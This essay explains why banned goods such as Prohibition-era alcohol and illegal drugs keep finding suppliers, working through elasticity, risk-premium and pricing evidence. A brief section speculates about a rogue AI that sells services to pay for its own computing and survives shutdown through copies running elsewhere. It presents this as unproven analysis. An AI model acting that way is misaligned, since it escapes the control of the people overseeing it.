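# Why banned goods that people keep buying find new suppliers, and whether demand could sustain rogue AI in the same way

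## Banned goods, their buyers and the suppliers who return

A prohibition is a legal ban on making or selling a good, which the state enforces by punishing those it catches. Governments have prohibited alcohol, cocaine, heroin and many other goods that many people still wanted. Where buyers keep paying, an illegal market forms, and police put much of their effort into removing sellers. Economists and criminologists have long disputed whether this shrinks the market or mostly changes who sells.

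Much of the modern work on the question goes back to Peter Reuter, who from the mid-1980s studied drugs as commodities that rational people buy and sell. Aziani (2026), in *On Reuter’s Contribution to Drug Policy Debate*, uses that work to explain why extra enforcement achieves less and less. Drugs cost much less near their source than on the street, so losses there barely raise the final price. Enforcement acts like a tax that hits sellers at random, and traffickers adapt to it.

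The pessimistic view is a chain of claims. A ban leaves many buyers willing to pay. Enforcement makes selling risky, which raises the price, and the higher price attracts people willing to take the risk. When police arrest one of them, his customers still want a supplier, and someone else steps in.

Any of these links can fail, and the following sections examine each one. Some buyers stop, whatever the price, because they want to obey the law. The price may also not rise. *Violence in Illicit Markets* (Prieger and Kulick, 2014), which a consulting firm funded under a contract with the tobacco company Altria, cites American cocaine as an example. Small buyers paid about $450 for a pure gram in 1981 and less than $200 by 1994, although annual federal spending on drug enforcement grew almost sevenfold between 1981 and 1998. Would-be sellers may lack the skill, equipment or nerve. An arrested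 supplier's place can also stay empty for a long time if the supplier controlled something that few others could provide.

### Price, risk and replacement

Demand is the amount buyers would buy at each price. A drinker might buy four bottles a month at $2 each and three at $4. Supply is the amount sellers would offer at each price. A farmer who distils a few gallons for his neighbours when whisky is cheap may buy a bigger still when the price rises.

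The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If a shop raises the price of a bottle by 10 percent, from $10 to $11, and its customers buy 95 bottles instead of 100, the elasticity is about −0.5. Economists call this demand inelastic because the quantity falls by a smaller percentage than the price rises, and the shop's revenue increases from $1,000 to $1,045. If the customers had bought only 80 bottles, demand would have been elastic and revenue would have fallen to $880.

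Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, show what this does to an illegal trade. They assume that many sellers compete, so that the price settles at the cost of supplying one unit, including the cost of dodging the police and of punishment. Write ε for the elasticity and Δc for the percentage by which enforcement raises that cost. Then, for small changes:

- the quantity sold changes by ε × Δc
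- total spending by buyers changes by (1 + ε) × Δc

If the price elasticity of demand, ε, is −0.5 and enforcement raises sellers' costs by 10 percent, buyers consume about 5 percent less but spend about 5 percent more. Sellers in this model earn nothing beyond their costs, so all of that spending goes into running the trade, on things such as boats, labour, bribes and compensation for time in prison. Tougher enforcement therefore draws resources into the trade even as consumption falls. If ε is below −1, spending falls along with consumption.

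This holds when enforcement targets only sellers. Prieger and Kulick add penalties for buyers, which reduce demand directly, and find that spending can then fall even where demand is inelastic. They also calculate that in a market with only a few large sellers, revenue can fall as enforcement rises.

The risk premium is the part of an illegal good's price that compensates sellers for the risk of prison, seizure or violence. A smuggler who loses one cargo in four has to recover the cost of all four from the three that arrive, so each of those must bring in a third more than if none were lost. That increase doesn't include any compensation for the risk of jail.

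According to Becker and colleagues, the risk premium under free competition only covers the extra expected punishment, so the average seller is no better off than before. Sellers who escape capture do earn more, because they collect the premium without being punished. The trade therefore most attracts people who think they can avoid arrest or who mind prison less than others do.

Replacement happens when new sellers take a removed supplier's place or the remaining sellers sell more to fill it. If police arrest a bootlegger with forty customers, his cousin may take them over, or two rivals may split them. Sellers can also stay in business by changing their methods. *The Drug War's Waterbed Effect* (Miron 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes a *Washington Post* report on a US Drug Enforcement Administration assessment. The agency's analysts found that deadly American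 military strikes on suspected smuggling boats had not affected the supply or price of cocaine in the United States. Traffickers had switched to larger boats and kept close to the coast, where US forces are less likely to fire.

### Alcohol in the United States, 1920 to 1933

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution and the National Prohibition Act, which enforced it, together banned making, transporting, importing, exporting and selling drinks containing 0.5 percent alcohol or more. Households could still keep liquor for themselves and their guests. The ban thus removed the lawful suppliers, but most of the buyers remained.

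Prohibition closed most of the legal alcohol trade in the United States. *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a history reprinted in *Skeptic*, reports that the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of distilleries fell by 85 percent, and most of those left made industrial alcohol. Of 318 wineries in 1914, 27 remained in 1925. The number of wholesalers fell by 96 percent and the number of legal retailers by 90 percent.

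Small producers were the first to replace the supply lost to Prohibition. The law still allowed grape growers to sell concentrate, which customers could turn into wine at home. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, large organisations in the city brewed beer and imported liquor, while thousands of families made their own to sell. Many established businessmen stayed out of the trade for fear of violence, and unknown young men did well in their absence.

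In 1929 President Herbert Hoover appointed the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, usually called the Wickersham Commission after its chairman, to find out why enforcement of Prohibition was going badly. The commission found in its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) that violations were cautious and fairly small in the first year or two. Lawbreakers had little organisation or experience, did not know how hard the government would press, and could not yet judge the demand or the profits. This changed markedly "soon after 1921".

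By the end of the 1920s, illicit distilling had become the chief source of supply. Federal officers seized 2,375 stills in 1913 and six times as many in 1929, when federal and state officers together seized well over twelve times the 1913 number. The commission thought the rise reflected more production at least as much as stricter enforcement. The raids did not seem to reduce the number of stills at work. Operators budgeted for seizures and promptly replaced lost equipment. They also paid their workers' fines, supported the families of those in prison and rehired the men on release, which one observer described to the commission as a "revolving personnel".

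Smuggling was similarly resilient. A smuggling organisation could make money if one boatload in five got through, and when officers broke up an organisation, its experienced members soon regrouped. Better coordination among the enforcement services visibly reduced traffic at Detroit, but traffic elsewhere on the river boundary between Lake Huron and Lake Erie grew by more than Detroit's had fallen. Canadian whisky also reached the United States through other territories. In the five years to 1929, declared exports from Canada to the British West Indies more than doubled and those to the tiny French islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon almost quadrupled, far beyond what the inhabitants could have drunk.

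Industrial alcohol was easier for the authorities to control, because fewer than thirty companies held the basic permits to produce it. Bootleggers obtained large amounts of it until about 1926, and less after that. The Wickersham Commission attributed the decline partly to tighter permits, but also noted that illicit distilling had become so efficient by then that bootleggers had less need of industrial alcohol. Since illicit distilling was growing as this supply shrank, the total supply of illegal liquor may not have fallen.

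How much people drank is harder to establish, since nobody kept records of illegal sales. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), inferred it from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimated that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level at the start of the ban, then rose to 60 to 70 percent over the next several years. On those figures, illegal suppliers replaced roughly half of the initial loss. The Wickersham Commission had already described the same pattern, though without estimating amounts. It found that drinking rose steadily after a brief early period, while arrests, deaths and hospital admissions stayed well below their levels before the ban.

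The ban may not have caused the drop of a third, because drunkenness arrests had already fallen for eight years in a row by 1920, through a period of war, higher liquor taxes and bans in many states. Dills, Jacobson and Miron tried to separate these influences in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, a later check on the 1991 estimates. They used police returns from up to 599 cities, collected by two campaigning groups, one against prohibition and one for it. Before 1920 the arrest figures tracked known alcohol consumption closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.89. From 1923 arrests levelled off at 36 to 52 percent below their average before 1918. But after allowing for state bans, wartime restrictions, taxes, income and the share of young adults in the population, the economists found that national prohibition accounted for a fall of 20 to 30 percent in 1920 to 1922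 and for no clear change in 1923 to 1925.

Other studies revised the estimates in the same direction. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, credited the national ban with a 10 to 20 percent reduction in deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease caused by heavy drinking. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, found a modest effect and could not rule out a small increase in drinking. One of his explanations concerns the second link of the chain: prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers could evade taxes and regulations cheaply. The commission had also taken the price of whisky as proof that enforcement against distillers was failing.

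These revisions deserve some caution. Miron is an author of all of them and of the original estimate, so they are not independent. The arrest data stop in 1925, and police may have changed how readily they arrested drunks. With so few years to compare, it is also hard to separate the ban's effect from that of other national changes, such as the rise in the liquor tax. The history in Skeptic gives prohibition more credit, noting that Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person just after repeal, less than half the level before the ban. But repeal came during the Depression, when many people had little to spend.

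The best-supported finding is that removing the legal alcohol industry cut drinking sharply for two or three years, until new suppliers learned the trade. Estimates of the lasting reduction range from almost nothing to about a third, depending largely on how much of the decline one attributes to the ban. In 1921, the policy would have looked much more effective than it later proved to be.

### Willing buyers and unwilling victims

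The chain of claims applies to trades with willing customers, such as bootlegging, but not to crimes such as burglary, where the victim has no reason to seek a new offender after the first is jailed. In a willing trade, both parties want the deal, so a buyer who loses one seller looks for another.

After one burglar is arrested, others may still find the open window. Predatory crime, in which the victim is unwilling, can therefore persist after an arrest, but it depends on opportunity, which locks or alarms can reduce without changing what anybody wants to buy. The victim also has a reason to call the police, whereas a drinker under Prohibition had no reason to report his bootlegger. Enforcement therefore had to rely on informers and undercover agents, and the Wickersham Commission observed that their methods disgusted many citizens and added to resentment of the law.

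Many crimes involve both a willing buyer and an unwilling victim. A burglar steals from a victim and sells to a willing dealer in stolen goods, and a hacker for hire attacks a target on behalf of a willing customer. In such cases, demand draws in replacement sellers of the goods or service, which harms victims as a result.

### The same question about AI

The problem takes three forms in AI markets. One involves lawful AI models whose developers refuse some customers, for instance because of where they live. Those customers may turn to a relay, an unauthorised reseller that passes their requests to the model through accounts it controls. The developer can close the accounts, but the customers still want the model. However, every request must reach a model that the developer runs, so the developer has a kind of control over supply that no government had over whisky.

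Another market serves people who want AI for crime, or who simply want an uncensored model, meaning one built or altered so that it does not refuse them. The seller can start from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own hardware. After a takedown, in which police or companies seize or close an online service, other people still have the copies they already downloaded.

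In the most speculative case, the seller is itself a rogue AI, meaning one that runs and acquires resources without any person or organisation controlling it. If such a system sold services and spent the proceeds on the computers it ran on, its customers would sustain it much as drinkers sustained bootleggers, though the customers might not know whom they were paying. Whether an AI could support itself this way is unproven. It would have to find buyers, collect payment and cover its costs while competing with lawful companies that do not need to hide. Unlike an arrested bootlegger, an AI that was shut down might have copies running elsewhere that could take over its customers.

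## Measuring how far buyers cut back when the price rises

If the price of whisky rises by a fifth and a drinker buys a tenth less, he pays his bootlegger more in total. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so for small changes its percentage change is the sum of the percentage changes in price and quantity. Becker and colleagues' formula for the change in spending, (1 + ε) × Δc, is this sum, because the price rises by the same percentage as sellers' costs, Δc, and the quantity changes by ε × Δc.

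Competition keeps the price in step with costs. If raids raise the cost of smuggling in a case of whisky from $50 to $60, smugglers lose money at the old price. Some leave, and the shortage pushes the price up until it covers the $60. If the price overshot to $70, the profit would attract new smugglers until the price fell back to $60. Any extra spending by buyers therefore pays for resources used in the trade, even though the trade delivers fewer cases.

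For a change as large as 20 percent the simple formula is inaccurate. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the exact rule is that the new quantity equals the old quantity × (new price ÷ old price)^ε. Starting from 1,000 cases at $50, a rise to $60 has these effects:

| Elasticity | Cases sold | Change in quantity | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 913 | −9% | $54,800 | +10% |
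| −0.9 | 849 | −15% | $50,900 | +2% |
| −1.0 | 833 | −17% | $50,000 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 761 | −24% | $45,600 | −9% |

The formula also holds for a monopolist if the elasticity is constant. But a monopolist would not stay at a price where demand is inelastic, because he could earn more by charging more and selling less. Becker and colleagues therefore thought that elasticity estimates near −0.5 ruled out a pure monopoly in drugs.

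### Estimates for illegal drugs

In 2006 Becker and colleagues wrote that there were no reliable estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs. The available estimates mostly suggested inelastic demand, with a central value of about −0.5. Gallet's 2014 review found an average of −0.33. *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs* (Payne, Manning and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 35 studies and found an average of about −0.9.

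The two reviews differ mainly in which estimates they include. A participation elasticity measures how the number of users changes with the price, while a conditional elasticity measures how much continuing users cut back. About half of the studies in Gallet's review estimated participation, which usually responds less to price, and Payne and colleagues excluded such estimates.

Sellers lose revenue both when customers quit and when they buy less. In a 1972 survey of students at the University of California, Los Angeles, the elasticity among those who already used marijuana was only about −0.3. But *Why Changes in Price Matter When Thinking About Marijuana Policy* (Pacula and Lundberg, 2014) reports that the total elasticity, which also covers the decision to use at all, was between −1.01 and −1.51. Payne and colleagues enter this study in their average at −0.3, so their average may understate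 the total response.

Individual estimates also vary widely around their average. They list 44 figures, one for each drug in each study, ranging from −2.44 for cocaine in the United Kingdom to +0.51 for methamphetamine in the United States. The positive figure would mean people bought more as the price rose. Fourteen of the 44 show elastic demand. The averages by drug are −0.79 for marijuana, −0.84 for cocaine, −0.94 for heroin and −1.08 for amphetamines, though the amphetamine average comes from only five studies.

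Some of the spread comes from differences in research methods. In many experiments, researchers ask drug users how much they would buy at various imagined prices. The ten estimates that Payne and colleagues mark as experimental average about −1.4, and the other 34 average about −0.8. People may overstate how much they would cut back, though they don't always. *The price elasticity of demand for heroin* (Olmstead and colleagues, 2015) compared regular heroin users' purchases, as the price they faced changed over time, with the same people's choices in laboratory scenarios. Both methods gave an elasticity of about −0.80.

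A Saudi study of khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, found a large gap between how much users had cut back and how much they said they would. In April 2015 Saudi Arabia tightened its border with Yemen, and the price of a bunch rose from between 100 and 150 riyals to about 600. El-Setouhy, Alsanosy and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of khat price increases on consumption behavior*, questioned 350 users two years later. Their average monthly spending had risen from 2,239 to 4,345 riyals. If the price roughly quadrupled and spending doubled, the amount they bought roughly halved, which implies an elasticity of about −0.5. Yet the same people said they would cut their daily amount by 24 percent if the price rose another 10 percent. The researchers concluded from answers like these that demand was elastic.

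The khat figures for actual spending are a clear case of enforcement raising revenue, but they omit anyone who had quit, because the researchers recruited only men who had chewed khat at least weekly for the previous four years. Buyers' true response to price was therefore probably stronger than −0.5.

Other estimates are so close to −1 that it is unclear whether spending rises or falls when the price goes up. In *EASI Drugs in the Streets of Colombia*, Montoya-Blandón and Ramírez–Hassan (2025) used a statistical model to sort 1,236 regular users from a national survey into a large recreational group and a smaller group with signs of addiction. For the recreational group, they could not distinguish the elasticity of marijuana, cocaine or basuco (a cheap cocaine residue) from −1.

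This evidence makes it likely that higher prices reduce drug use substantially. It is much weaker on whether they raise or lower sellers' revenue. With an elasticity of −0.5, a crackdown that raised the price by 20 percent would noticeably increase revenue, but with an elasticity of −0.9 the increase would be too small to detect in most data.

### Heavy users and slow responses

A small group of heavy users buys most of the drugs, so the effect of a price rise on total sales depends largely on how they respond. They could cut back less than occasional users, because dependence makes it hard to do so, or more, because a price rise matters more to someone who spends much of his income on a drug.

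The evidence is just as divided. In *Illicit Drug Use Among Arrestees and Drug Prices*, Dave used urine tests of people under arrest, many of them heavy users. A 10 percent higher cocaine price reduced the share testing positive by only about 1.7 percent. However, a daily user who halves his dose can still test positive, so the tests miss part of the response. For marijuana, Pacula and Lundberg cite price elasticities among arrestees from −0.26 to −2.79. Payne and colleagues report elasticities of −1.7 to −2.1 for near-daily users in France, but about −0.04 for frequent users in an American study.

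Young people deciding whether to start respond more consistently to price. Pacula and Lundberg conclude that a 10 percent fall in the price of marijuana increases the number of new users under 18 by 3 to 5 percent. In Australia, higher prices delayed the start of use but had no clear effect on quitting.

This is one reason to expect a stronger response in the long run. A price rise may barely reduce current users' consumption but keep some teenagers from starting, so that total consumption falls gradually as older users stop. Becker and colleagues' theory of addiction provides another reason, which is that people who use less now want less later. Payne and colleagues found that long-run estimates were larger than short-run ones. If demand is inelastic at first and elastic later, a lasting price rise could increase sellers' revenue for a few years before reducing it.

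### Hidden prices and quantities

Nobody publishes sales figures for cocaine, so researchers have estimated quantities from surveys, emergency-room visits and drug tests, and prices from undercover agents' purchases. Heavy users are especially hard to count because many are homeless or don't answer surveys. Dave also found that arrestees under-reported their use, which biased the elasticities researchers calculated from their answers.

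The price is ambiguous because purity varies. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) explains that if a gram of powder costs $100 and is half cocaine, a pure gram costs $200. A dealer who is short of supply can dilute the powder and keep charging $100. Buyers often don't know the purity when they pay, so it is unclear which price they respond to. A stronger drug may also explain the odd result for methamphetamine, where people seemed to buy more at a higher price.

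Even with good records, cause and effect are hard to separate. When a drug becomes fashionable, people buy more of it and bid up its price, which makes them look indifferent to price. Demand can also fall while the price is falling. Caulkins and Reuter put the American price of cocaine in 2005 at 25 percent of its 1985 level, after adjusting for purity and inflation. With a constant elasticity of −0.5, consumption should have doubled. The available indicators suggest that it fell instead, so something other than the price of cocaine must have reduced demand. Midgette and Reuter (2024) suggest that cheaper methamphetamine may have caused a more recent decline in cocaine use.

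Elasticity estimates depend on how price is measured, even for ordinary cigarettes. *Effects of the illicit market on the price elasticity of cigarette consumption*, a study of Brazilian smokers, put the elasticity for buyers of legal cigarettes at about −0.4 using the price each person paid and about −0.9 using state average prices. Buyers of illicit cigarettes were less sensitive to price on both measures, with elasticities of −0.20 to −0.35.

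### Large price rises

Analysts often apply an elasticity measured over small price changes to large ones. With a constant elasticity of −0.5, a tenfold price rise would increase a user's weekly spending on a drug from $100 to $316. Many users could not afford that. Once a buyer is spending all he can, any further price rise forces him to cut the quantity in proportion, which is an elasticity of −1.

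One experiment tested prices from $0 to $160 for a marijuana joint. According to *Characteristics that influence purchase choice for cannabis products*, a review of such studies, demand was inelastic up to about $15 and elastic above that. The purchases were hypothetical, so the threshold is uncertain. Still, moderate enforcement could plausibly raise sellers' revenue, while much harsher enforcement could lower it if it pushed the price well above that threshold.

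### Substitutes

Buyers also cut back more when they can switch to something else. The same review found that users became more sensitive to the price of illegal cannabis when legal cannabis was available. Substitutes can also be illegal, as when some Colombian users replace cocaine with basuco. Other drugs are complements, which people use together, so a higher price for one reduces sales of both. *Trading apples for oranges* (Jofre-Bonet and Petry, 2006) reports an experiment in which heroin addicts treated cocaine, marijuana and alcohol as complements to heroin, and Valium and cigarettes as substitutes.

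The most detailed evidence on switching comes from Hydra, an online drug market that served mainly Russia until American and German police closed it in 2022. *Illegal Drug Use and Government Policy* (Goonetilleke, Karpova and colleagues, 2025) uses listings and customer reviews collected from the site for over a year to estimate how buyers chose between drugs. The median elasticity for a single drug product was −3.6, much larger in magnitude than the averages above. The model also closely predicted how far hashish purchases fell in the first four months of a 2019 shortage, when police operations abroad and a large seizure in Russia made the drug scarce and expensive.

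Even with an elasticity of −3.6, a 10 percent price rise would not necessarily reduce drug use by a third, because some buyers switched to another product. The data also covered only Hydra, so anyone who went back to a street dealer counted as having stopped. Buyers can compare products more easily on a website than on the street. The model left out changes in addiction over time, and the researchers inferred sales from listings and reviews because they could not see the transactions.

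The study also shows how substitutes alter the revenue formula. Let s be a drug's share of all spending on drugs. If its price rises by one percent, total spending on all drugs changes by:

s × (1 + ε) + the extra spending on other drugs

Suppose the targeted drug accounts for 20 percent of total drug revenue and has an elasticity of −1.5. A 1 percent rise in its price then cuts revenue from that drug by about 0.5 percent, which lowers total revenue by 0.10 percent. If revenue from the other drugs, the remaining 80 percent, increases by 0.15 percent, it adds 0.12 percent to the total. Total revenue therefore rises by about 0.02 percent, even though demand for the targeted drug is elastic.

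Goonetilleke and colleagues used this approach to test Becker's concern that enforcement could enrich the trade. They found that raising the price of any of the eight major drug types they examined would reduce total drug revenue, though for some only slightly. A 10 percent rise in the price of amphetamine would reduce revenue from that drug by about 13 percent. Total drug revenue would fall by 1.6 percent if nobody switched to other drugs, but by only 0.4 percent with switching. Amphetamine has two close substitutes, MDMA and mephedrone, and the model predicted that 38 percent of its consumers would move to another drug if it disappeared, compared with 18 percent for α-PVP, a synthetic stimulant without close substitutes.

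### Search time, fraud and fear of arrest

Becker and colleagues define the full price of an illegal purchase as the money a buyer pays plus the inconvenience and legal punishment he faces. A buyer might pay $40, spend an hour worth $20 to him finding a dealer, and be willing to pay another $20 to avoid the risks of fraud and arrest. His full price is then $80. If the dealer charges 10 percent more, the full price rises by only 5 percent. If he then buys 5 percent less, his elasticity is −0.5 measured against the dealer's price but −1 measured against the full price.

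The distinction matters for revenue because dealers receive only the money part of the full price. If finding a dealer took two hours instead of one, the full price would rise by a quarter, but the dealer would still charge $40. Each purchase the buyer gave up would reduce the dealer's revenue by $40, with no price increase to offset the loss.

Buyers on Hydra cared about risk and inconvenience. Sellers hid drugs around a city for customers to collect, and customers preferred packages hidden above ground or attached by a magnet over buried ones, which were riskier and less convenient to retrieve. They also preferred shops with a "trusted seller" label, as you would expect when no court can make a dealer refund a customer.

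The evidence on legal risk is mixed. Pacula and Lundberg cite an estimate that raising the share of marijuana users arrested for possession by 10 percent would reduce the share of young adults who use it by 1.6 to 2 percent. Raising the typical fine by 10 percent would reduce that share by only 0.08 percent. Beliefs about health may matter more. In another study they cite, a 10 percent fall in the perceived harm of marijuana increased the share of young people using it by 28.7 percent.

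People who don't know a dealer can't buy marijuana at any price. Jacobi and Sovinsky (2016), in *Marijuana on Main Street*, argue that ordinary demand estimates are biased because they ignore this difference in access. Using Australian data, they predicted that legalisation would increase use by 48 percent by making marijuana easier to get and removing its stigma. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the price would have to reach $158 a gram, about four times what buyers paid under prohibition, to keep teenage use from rising.

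## Working out what risk adds to the price and who keeps it

How much a crackdown shrinks a market depends partly on how far it raises the price and partly on how buyers respond. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the theory of the risk premium, which holds that dealers want extra pay for danger, just as miners and deep-sea divers do. Caulkins and Reuter, who revisited the theory in 2010, compare enforcement to a tax that sellers pass on to buyers.

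The theory depends on easy entry into the trade, and Caulkins and MacCoun (2003) set out its reasoning in *Limited Rationality and the Limits of Supply Reduction*. People sell drugs mainly for money, they need little skill or capital to start, and established dealers are too scattered to keep newcomers out. New dealers therefore keep arriving until dealing is worth no more than the next best job, once its dangers are taken into account. A dealer's ordinary business expenses are small, so most of his markup must be compensation for danger.

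Caulkins and MacCoun illustrate this with estimates for regular street dealers in Washington, DC, in the 1980s. These dealers made an average of $27,000 a year after paying for their drugs. Against that stood the following risks:

| Risk in a year of regular selling | Assumed cost to the dealer | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7% chance of serious injury | $30,000 | $2,100 |
| 1.4% chance of death | $7,500 for each percentage point | $10,500 |
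| 22% chance of prison, for 18 months on average | $27,000 for each year inside | $8,910 |

That leaves about $5,500, or $6.65 for each hour of selling. The dealers who also had lawful jobs earned a median of $7 an hour in them, so the theory fits well. But the fit depends on guesses about how dealers value injury, death and prison. If they valued their own lives at half the assumed amount, the return from dealing would be about $13 an hour.

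### The price of cocaine in 1990

Caulkins and Reuter (1998), in *What Price Data Tell Us About Drug Markets*, applied the same approach to the whole cocaine trade. They divided the American retail price in 1990 into these parts:

| Component | Share of the retail price |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizure of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
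| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

Prison and violence together account for 57 percent of the price. Most of the cost of importing is also payment for risk. Caulkins and Reuter write in their 2010 article that FedEx would carry a kilogram of a legal good from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50. A kilogram of cocaine cost less than $1,500 on leaving Colombia and about $15,000 in Miami. They don't attribute the difference of about $13,500 to monopoly profit, because many smugglers compete for the work.

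Illegality also raises labour costs. Simple machines could dilute and package cocaine far more cheaply, but dealers do it by hand because police might find and seize the machines. Dealers also hold only small stocks at the point of sale and have to watch for robbers and police.

The largest figure in the table, the estimate for physical risk, is among the least certain. It comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine market was near its peak and had attracted many violent young men. Dealers in other places or later years may have needed much less compensation for the danger.

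Most of the price increase happens close to the customer, even though smugglers make the largest fortunes. Caulkins and Reuter explain this with invented but plausible numbers. A smuggler who wants $5 million a year for his risks and moves 500 kilograms in that time must add $10 a gram to the price. A street dealer who wants only $50,000 a year but sells half a kilogram must add $100 a gram. Later price data show the same pattern. A pure kilogram of cocaine cost about $2,400 on export from Colombia, $19,000 wholesale in Los Angeles and $122,000 at American retail prices.

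It is less clear how much a cost imposed on smugglers raises the retail price. Suppose heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the American border and $500,000 in small bags in Chicago, and better border control raises the import price to $75,000. If each dealer passes on only the extra $25,000, the retail price rises by about 5 percent. But some of a dealer's costs rise with the value of his stock, since more valuable drugs are more tempting to steal. If all costs grew in proportion to value, the retail price would rise by 50 percent.

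Economists call these the additive and multiplicative models. American cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the multiplicative model, since wholesale and retail prices moved in proportion. But both were mostly falling, and something else may have pushed them down together. Caulkins and Reuter suspect that prices actually behave in a way that is between the two models.

### A formula for the price

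Becker and colleagues turned the theory into a formula. In their competitive market, a captured seller loses his goods and suffers a punishment, and the price of one unit is:

P = (c + A)(1 + t) + tF

- c is what it would cost to supply the unit legally.
- A is the avoidance cost, meaning everything a seller spends because he has to hide. It includes the cost of inefficient production and of doing without courts to enforce contracts.
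- t is the odds of capture, the number of units caught for each unit that gets through.
- F is the punishment for each captured unit, expressed as the amount of money that would be equally bad for the seller.

Suppose c is $10, A is $20 and t is 0.25. For every four units that reach a buyer, one is lost, so each unit sold has to cover a quarter of a lost unit and a quarter of a punishment. The table shows the price when F is $100 and when it is $200:

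| Part of the price | F = $100 | F = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cost, c | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Avoidance, A | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Replacing lost goods, t(c + A) | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Compensation for punishment, tF | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| Price, P | $62.50 | $87.50 |

Doubling the punishment therefore raises the price by 40 percent, from $62.50 to $87.50, provided that sellers don't change their methods. They would probably spend more on avoiding capture, because it now brings a heavier penalty. If an extra $6 a unit on concealment cut the odds of capture from 0.25 to 0.20, the price with the harsher punishment would be $83.20. When F was $100, the same spending would have raised the price from $62.50 to $63.20, so sellers would not have bothered. The $87.50 is thus an upper limit, and some of the money that buyers pay because of a harsher law is spent on concealment.

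### Who keeps the extra money

A seller who escapes capture spends c + A = $30 on each unit, so he earns $32.50 a unit when the price is $62.50 and $57.50 when it is $87.50. The harsher punishment appears to have made dealing much more profitable.

But one unit in five is captured. With F at $100, a typical seller who tries to sell five units earns $32.50 on each of four, or $130 in total. On the fifth, he loses the $30 he spent and suffers a punishment equivalent to losing another $100, which cancels the $130. With F at $200, he gains $230 on the four units and loses $230 on the fifth. His expected profit is zero in both cases.

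Accounting profit, as Aziani uses the term, is the cash a drug seller takes in beyond his expenses. Economic profit also subtracts the value of the seller's risks. Tougher enforcement can raise accounting profit without raising economic profit, so it is misleading to say that prohibition simply makes drug dealing more profitable.

If the good were legal and carried a tax of $52.50, buyers would pay the same $62.50, but the government would receive the $52.50. Under the ban, sellers spend $27.50 of that on hiding and on replacing lost goods. They keep the other $25, but it only offsets the harm of the prison terms that some of them serve.

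Caulkins and Reuter cite Levitt and Venkatesh's study of a Chicago gang's accounts from the mid-1990s, which found a few big winners and many losers, as in a lottery. Dealers sold about $1,000 worth of drugs a month, and the "foot soldiers" received about $470. Caulkins and Reuter worry about the example that the winners, who are also the visible ones, set for young people with poor job prospects.

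Expected profit is zero only if all sellers are alike. Suppose a few of them mind prison less, so that they count a punishment as a $60 loss when most sellers count it as a $100 loss. They still receive $62.50 a unit, the price that keeps the others in business. For every five units they try to sell, they gain $130 on four and lose $90 on the fifth, which leaves $40. If the punishment doubles for everyone, their profit doubles to $80. Harsher sentences can enrich the people whom prison deters least, as long as there are too few of them to supply the whole market.

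### Rising imprisonment and falling prices

American drug prices fell after 1980 as enforcement grew, the opposite of what we would expect if risk drives the price. Kuziemko and Levitt (2004), in *An empirical analysis of imprisoning drug offenders*, report that the number of people in American prisons whose most serious crime was a drug offence rose from about 24,000 in 1980 to nearly 400,000 in 2000. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller's risk of prison was more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985. In this period the price of cocaine fell to a quarter of its earlier level, and heroin prices also fell. Basov, Jacobson and Miron (2001), in *Prohibition and the Market for Illegal Drugs*, call this combination a puzzle.

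The cost breakdown shows roughly how badly the simple theory failed. If compensation for prison was 24 percent of the price, a fivefold increase in the risk should have added another 96 percent, nearly doubling the price. The calculation is crude because the 24 percent applies to 1990, when the risk had already been rising for some years, but the theory still predicted the wrong direction.

The risk to each cocaine seller must have increased substantially between 1988 and 2000, because the estimated number of chronic users fell by about a third while the number of drug prisoners kept rising. In the early 1980s, though, the market may have grown faster than the number of prisoners, which would have spread enforcement more thinly.

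A better explanation has to account for when the price of cocaine fell. It fell steeply in the 1980s, changed little in the 1990s, and fell by about another 25 percent between 2000 and 2007, the last year in Caulkins and Reuter's series.

Cheaper distribution fits the 1980s best. Cocaine was new as a mass-market drug in 1980, and Caulkins and MacCoun suggest that early dealers may have earned unusually high profits, which shrank as others learned of the opportunity. Traffickers may also have become more efficient, as computer makers did. Their main route into the United States moved from Miami to the south-west border during the decade. In retail, street dealers replaced well-off people who had supplied their friends. Many of these street dealers were young men with few other ways to earn money, so they may have accepted lower pay.

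Enforcement may even have encouraged some of this change. Kleiman argued that pressure on marijuana smugglers led them to switch to cocaine, which is easier to hide. The usual objection is that competition should have made dealers cut whatever costs they could, even without police pressure. Caulkins and MacCoun accept that enforcement may have had this effect in particular cases, but doubt that it explains the overall fall in prices.

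Less violence is a more likely cause of the later decline in prices. Violent crime in the United States has fallen markedly since the early 1990s, and cocaine users have grown older. People over 40 made up 15 percent of those entering treatment for cocaine in 1992 and 47 percent in 2006. If the sellers aged too, they may have needed less compensation for the risk of being robbed or shot. But even if all the compensation for physical risk had disappeared, the 1990 price would have fallen by only a third. A decline in violence that began in the 1990s also can't explain the fall in prices during the 1980s.

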